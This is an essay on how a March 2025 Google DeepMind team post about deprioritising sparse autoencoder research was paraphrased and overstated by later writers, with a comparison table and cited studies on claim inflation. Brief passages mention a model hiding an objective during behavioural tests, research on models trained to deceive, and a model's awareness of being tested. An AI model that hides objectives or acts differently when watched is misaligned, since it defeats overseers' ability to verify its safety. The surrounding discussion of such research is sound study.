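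The blogger agarriga correctly attributes the claim to Google DeepMind's interpretability team but changes nearly everything else, writing that the team members "were stopping work on them [SAEs] and starting to work on probes instead". "Stopping" is partly right, because the team had all but stopped trying to improve SAEs. But the team had said it would keep using them, and six of the eight signatories went on to produce the large new set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released in December 2025.

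Probes weren't among the three new directions either. Four of the eight later helped build probes for Gemini, so agarriga's sentence is a better description of what some of them went on to do than of the announcement. The sentence also comes from someone defending SAEs against what the same post calls an overcorrection, so a method's supporters can exaggerate its rejection too.

The broadest wording is in a paper about regulation, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026). Seth and Sankarapu argue that new laws require evidence about properties that behavioural tests cannot establish, such as hidden objectives, because a model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as one that never had it. In the introduction, they write that "frontier-lab interpretability research deprioritised ambitious circuit-level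 programmes". This wording attributes the decision to leading AI companies in general and extends it to any attempt to trace a model's circuits.

Later in the paper, Seth and Sankarapu narrow this to "a DeepMind-side shift" and name Anthropic as a counterexample. They still conclude that the emphasis has moved at "the largest non-Anthropic frontier labs", in the plural. The three documents they cite for the shift itself, including the March post, all come from Google DeepMind. (Their reference list also credits the post to Joseph Bloom, who didn't sign it.)

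The wording matters more to Seth and Sankarapu's argument than to Hendrycks and Hiscott's. Seth and Sankarapu cite the retreat from interpretability, along with changes such as the UK AI Safety Institute's new name, to argue that the gap between what laws require and what auditors can check is "structural rather than transient". They propose to narrow the gap with three kinds of evidence from inside the model, the first of which is linear probes. But the post by Smith and colleagues, which they count as part of the retreat, praised linear probes as very effective and needing little compute, so at least some of the retreat was a move towards the evidence Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to have.

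The table sets the eight wordings side by side. A dash means that the passage doesn't cover the point.

| Source | Who decided or reported | Which work, and how much less | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott, newsletter | The company | Mechanistic interpretability, deprioritized | Harmful-intent test, later in the article |
| AI Frontiers website | Researchers at the company | SAEs, deprioritized | Harmful-intent test, later in the article |
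| Apolo | The company | SAE work, lower priority | – |
| Longterm Wiki | The company | SAE research, deprioritized | Worse than simple probes on "downstream tasks" |
| Chanin | The company | – | Negative result on one probing task |
| Peng and colleagues | Smith and colleagues, by name | – | Critics' negative results, all on known concepts |
| agarriga | The team | SAEs, stopped | The team's disappointment |
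| Seth and Sankarapu | Leading labs, later mostly DeepMind | Ambitious circuit-level research, deprioritized | Worse than probes on "downstream tasks" |

Writers keep the method most often, with six of the eight writers or pairs of writers naming SAEs when they first mention the post. Fewer keep the speaker, as five of the eight passages name one or more companies in that role. None of the wordings quoted here includes "fundamental" or "for the moment". Eight passages found through a search can't show how common each change is, but they show that a writer can get one condition exactly right and lose the next.

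Even the team shortened its claim when it announced the new set of SAEs in December. It wrote that it had deprioritized "fundamental research on tools like SAEs", keeping "fundamental" but dropping "for the moment". After nine months, the shorter version may have been a fair description.

### The authors' title and talks

The claim is already broader in the post's title than in its text. The title has "Deprioritising SAE Research" without "fundamental" or "for the moment", and "Downstream Tasks" in the plural. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists the post by title among Google DeepMind's work, so readers who find it there see the broader claim without the text that qualifies it, and a writer who simply copies the title repeats that claim.

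The title identifies the source of the claim by ending with "GDM Mech Interp Team Progress Update #2" in brackets, where GDM stands for Google DeepMind. Most of the paraphrases left this out. The bracketed text may also have confused some readers, because "Mech Interp" appears a few words after "Deprioritising" and a hurried reader could take it as the thing being deprioritised. It is unclear whether that happened with the newsletter.

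Where the post was published may have encouraged people to name the company instead of the team. Chanin cites a copy on Medium, where the account name is Google DeepMind Safety Research. Readers there see the company's name before the names of eight researchers.

Nanda was blunter in the December 2025 talk than the team was in writing, saying that when researchers already know which concept they want, SAEs "lost to dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes". That sentence includes the condition that the concept is already known, but people are more likely to remember "lost to dumb things".

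Earlier in the talk, Nanda said, with an expletive, that ambitious reverse-engineering had been basically useless. Nanda was discussing Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, and seems to have meant that reverse-engineering hadn't helped with that problem. Someone who quoted the remark alone could present it as the team leader's verdict on the entire goal.

The post's form made the conditions easier to lose. It combined a change of priorities with the details of one experiment, which Nanda called "a more emotionally salient" reason for the change than the others. Readers probably felt the same. It is easier to retell that a team ran a test, got negative results and changed course than that several groups' results and a list of known flaws gradually added up. In the comments, a note on why the forum had featured the post praised the authors for "communicating a deeper shift in response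 to those negative results", though it also approved of how well they had judged the size of the shift.

### Research on how claims grow

Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured this kind of widening in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether a summary turned a result about the people in a study into a statement about people in general, put a past-tense finding into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

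Most of the models made results broader even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people, and found that the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 20% of the human summaries had been too broad, this ratio would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries were, a little under three times the share. All ten models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

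Two of the three changes also happened to the March post. Smith and colleagues wrote that SAEs "underperformed" linear probes, describing an experimental result. Seth and Sankarapu write "underperform", which sounds like a lasting fact about the method. agarriga describes meeting people who say that SAEs don't work, "implying I should work on something else", which turns the result into career advice. These changes don't show that a language model wrote any of the paraphrases, because people make them too, though less often in the summaries that Peters and Chin-Yee examined.

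Claims can also become stronger as researchers cite one another. Steven Greenberg (2009), in *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*, traced the citations among 242 medical papers on the belief that the protein beta amyloid injures the muscles of people with a particular muscle disease. Authors tended to cite papers that supported the belief and neglect those with evidence against it. Many papers repeated the belief without having any data on it. Some authors cited a hypothesis as established fact, and later authors could then cite them as support.

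Nothing like that has happened to the March post. Apolo, Chanin, Peng and colleagues, and Seth and Sankarapu all cite it directly, so whatever changed in the claim changed in one step, and anyone can compare the post with the citing paper in a few minutes. A paper that cited Seth and Sankarapu for the claim that AI companies are retreating from interpretability would be harder to check, because its readers would have to go back through two papers to find that the evidence came from one company.

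Neither study looked at decisions about what to work on, and claims about those decisions probably get broader partly for reasons of their own. A company's name means more to most readers than a team's. "Mechanistic interpretability" is a little more familiar than "sparse autoencoders", a term writers have to explain to general readers. Writers also tend to mention a decision to illustrate a trend, and a decision about a whole field does that better than one about a single tool. These are guesses, but they fit the newsletter sentence, which opens an article about the prospects of the whole field.

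### Restating the claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues faced a related problem in their survey of SAE research. They recorded each study $s$ as

$$T(s) = (D_s, O_s, F_s; Z_s),$$

where $D_s$ is the design of the SAE, $O_s$ is what the researchers did with it, $F_s$ is the task, and $Z_s$ holds the details of the set-up, such as the model, the layer, the data and the labels. Two studies that look contradictory often turn out to differ in one of these.

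Their scheme is for performance claims, and a priority claim needs different questions. Eight questions cover the March announcement. The second column of the table shows the effect of leaving each answer out of a sentence like the one in the newsletter.

| Question | Effect of leaving out the answer |
| --- | --- |
| Who decided? | Readers may take one team's choice for company policy |
| Which work? | Readers may think the team is giving up interpretability |
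| For how long? | Small, if the verb means "do less"; large, if it means "stop" |
| What did they test the method on? | None, if the sentence gives no reason for the decision |
| What did they compare it with? | None, if the sentence gives no reason for the decision |
| What was their goal? | Small in a news item; large for someone choosing a project |
| What will they do instead? | Small, if the sentence names SAEs |
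| What would change their mind? | Small in a news item; large for someone who works on SAEs |

A full version of the newsletter sentence answers all eight:

In March 2025, eight members of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team wrote that the team would, for now, do less research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders but would keep using them. The team wanted methods that help with practical tasks. In its own test, sparse autoencoders were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful requests that differed from the training data, and other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and unlearning. The team planned to compare versions of models, study models trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length. It might return to this research if it found an important and tractable direction, or if the method's main flaws became much less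 serious.

That is far too long for the first line of an article. This version has 28 words:

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would do less research for now on improving sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method, but would still use them.

The short version leaves out the test, the baseline, the goal, the new projects and the conditions under which the team would return to the method. None of these details changes what the team decided, so the short version is incomplete but accurate.

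A writer who leaves out the test and the baseline should also leave out the reason for the decision. Adding "because they did worse than a simpler method" makes the harmful-intent test sound decisive, though Smith and colleagues said it wasn't enough on its own. Giving no reason is safer than giving one of several. Readers who want to build a detector need the task and the comparison but not the decision, so a writer addressing them can leave out the decision instead, as Chanin's paper does.

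People repeating the claim can drop some conditions only if they keep others. "The team will work less on SAEs" is accurate without "fundamental", because the team can work less on a method and still use it. "The team has stopped work on SAEs" is wrong without "fundamental". Even with that word it is slightly overstated, because the team made some improvements to SAEs for the December release. Similarly, "for now" matters less after "do less" than after "stop", because people expect priorities to change.

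The method's name is the most important detail to keep. "A Google DeepMind team is deprioritizing interpretability" is false even if the writer includes the date, the goal and the baseline. Attributing the decision to the team rather than the company is nearly as important in an article that compares companies, as Hendrycks and Hiscott's does when it turns from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. In a technical paper that cites the post for its results, "DeepMind" is a common shorthand and misleads hardly anyone.

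Lack of space is a poor excuse for the newsletter's wording. The newsletter's opening sentence has 15 words, and "In March this year, a Google DeepMind team announced it was deprioritizing research on sparse autoencoders" has 16. The website version has 21, and most of the extra words explain to newcomers what sparse autoencoders are for.
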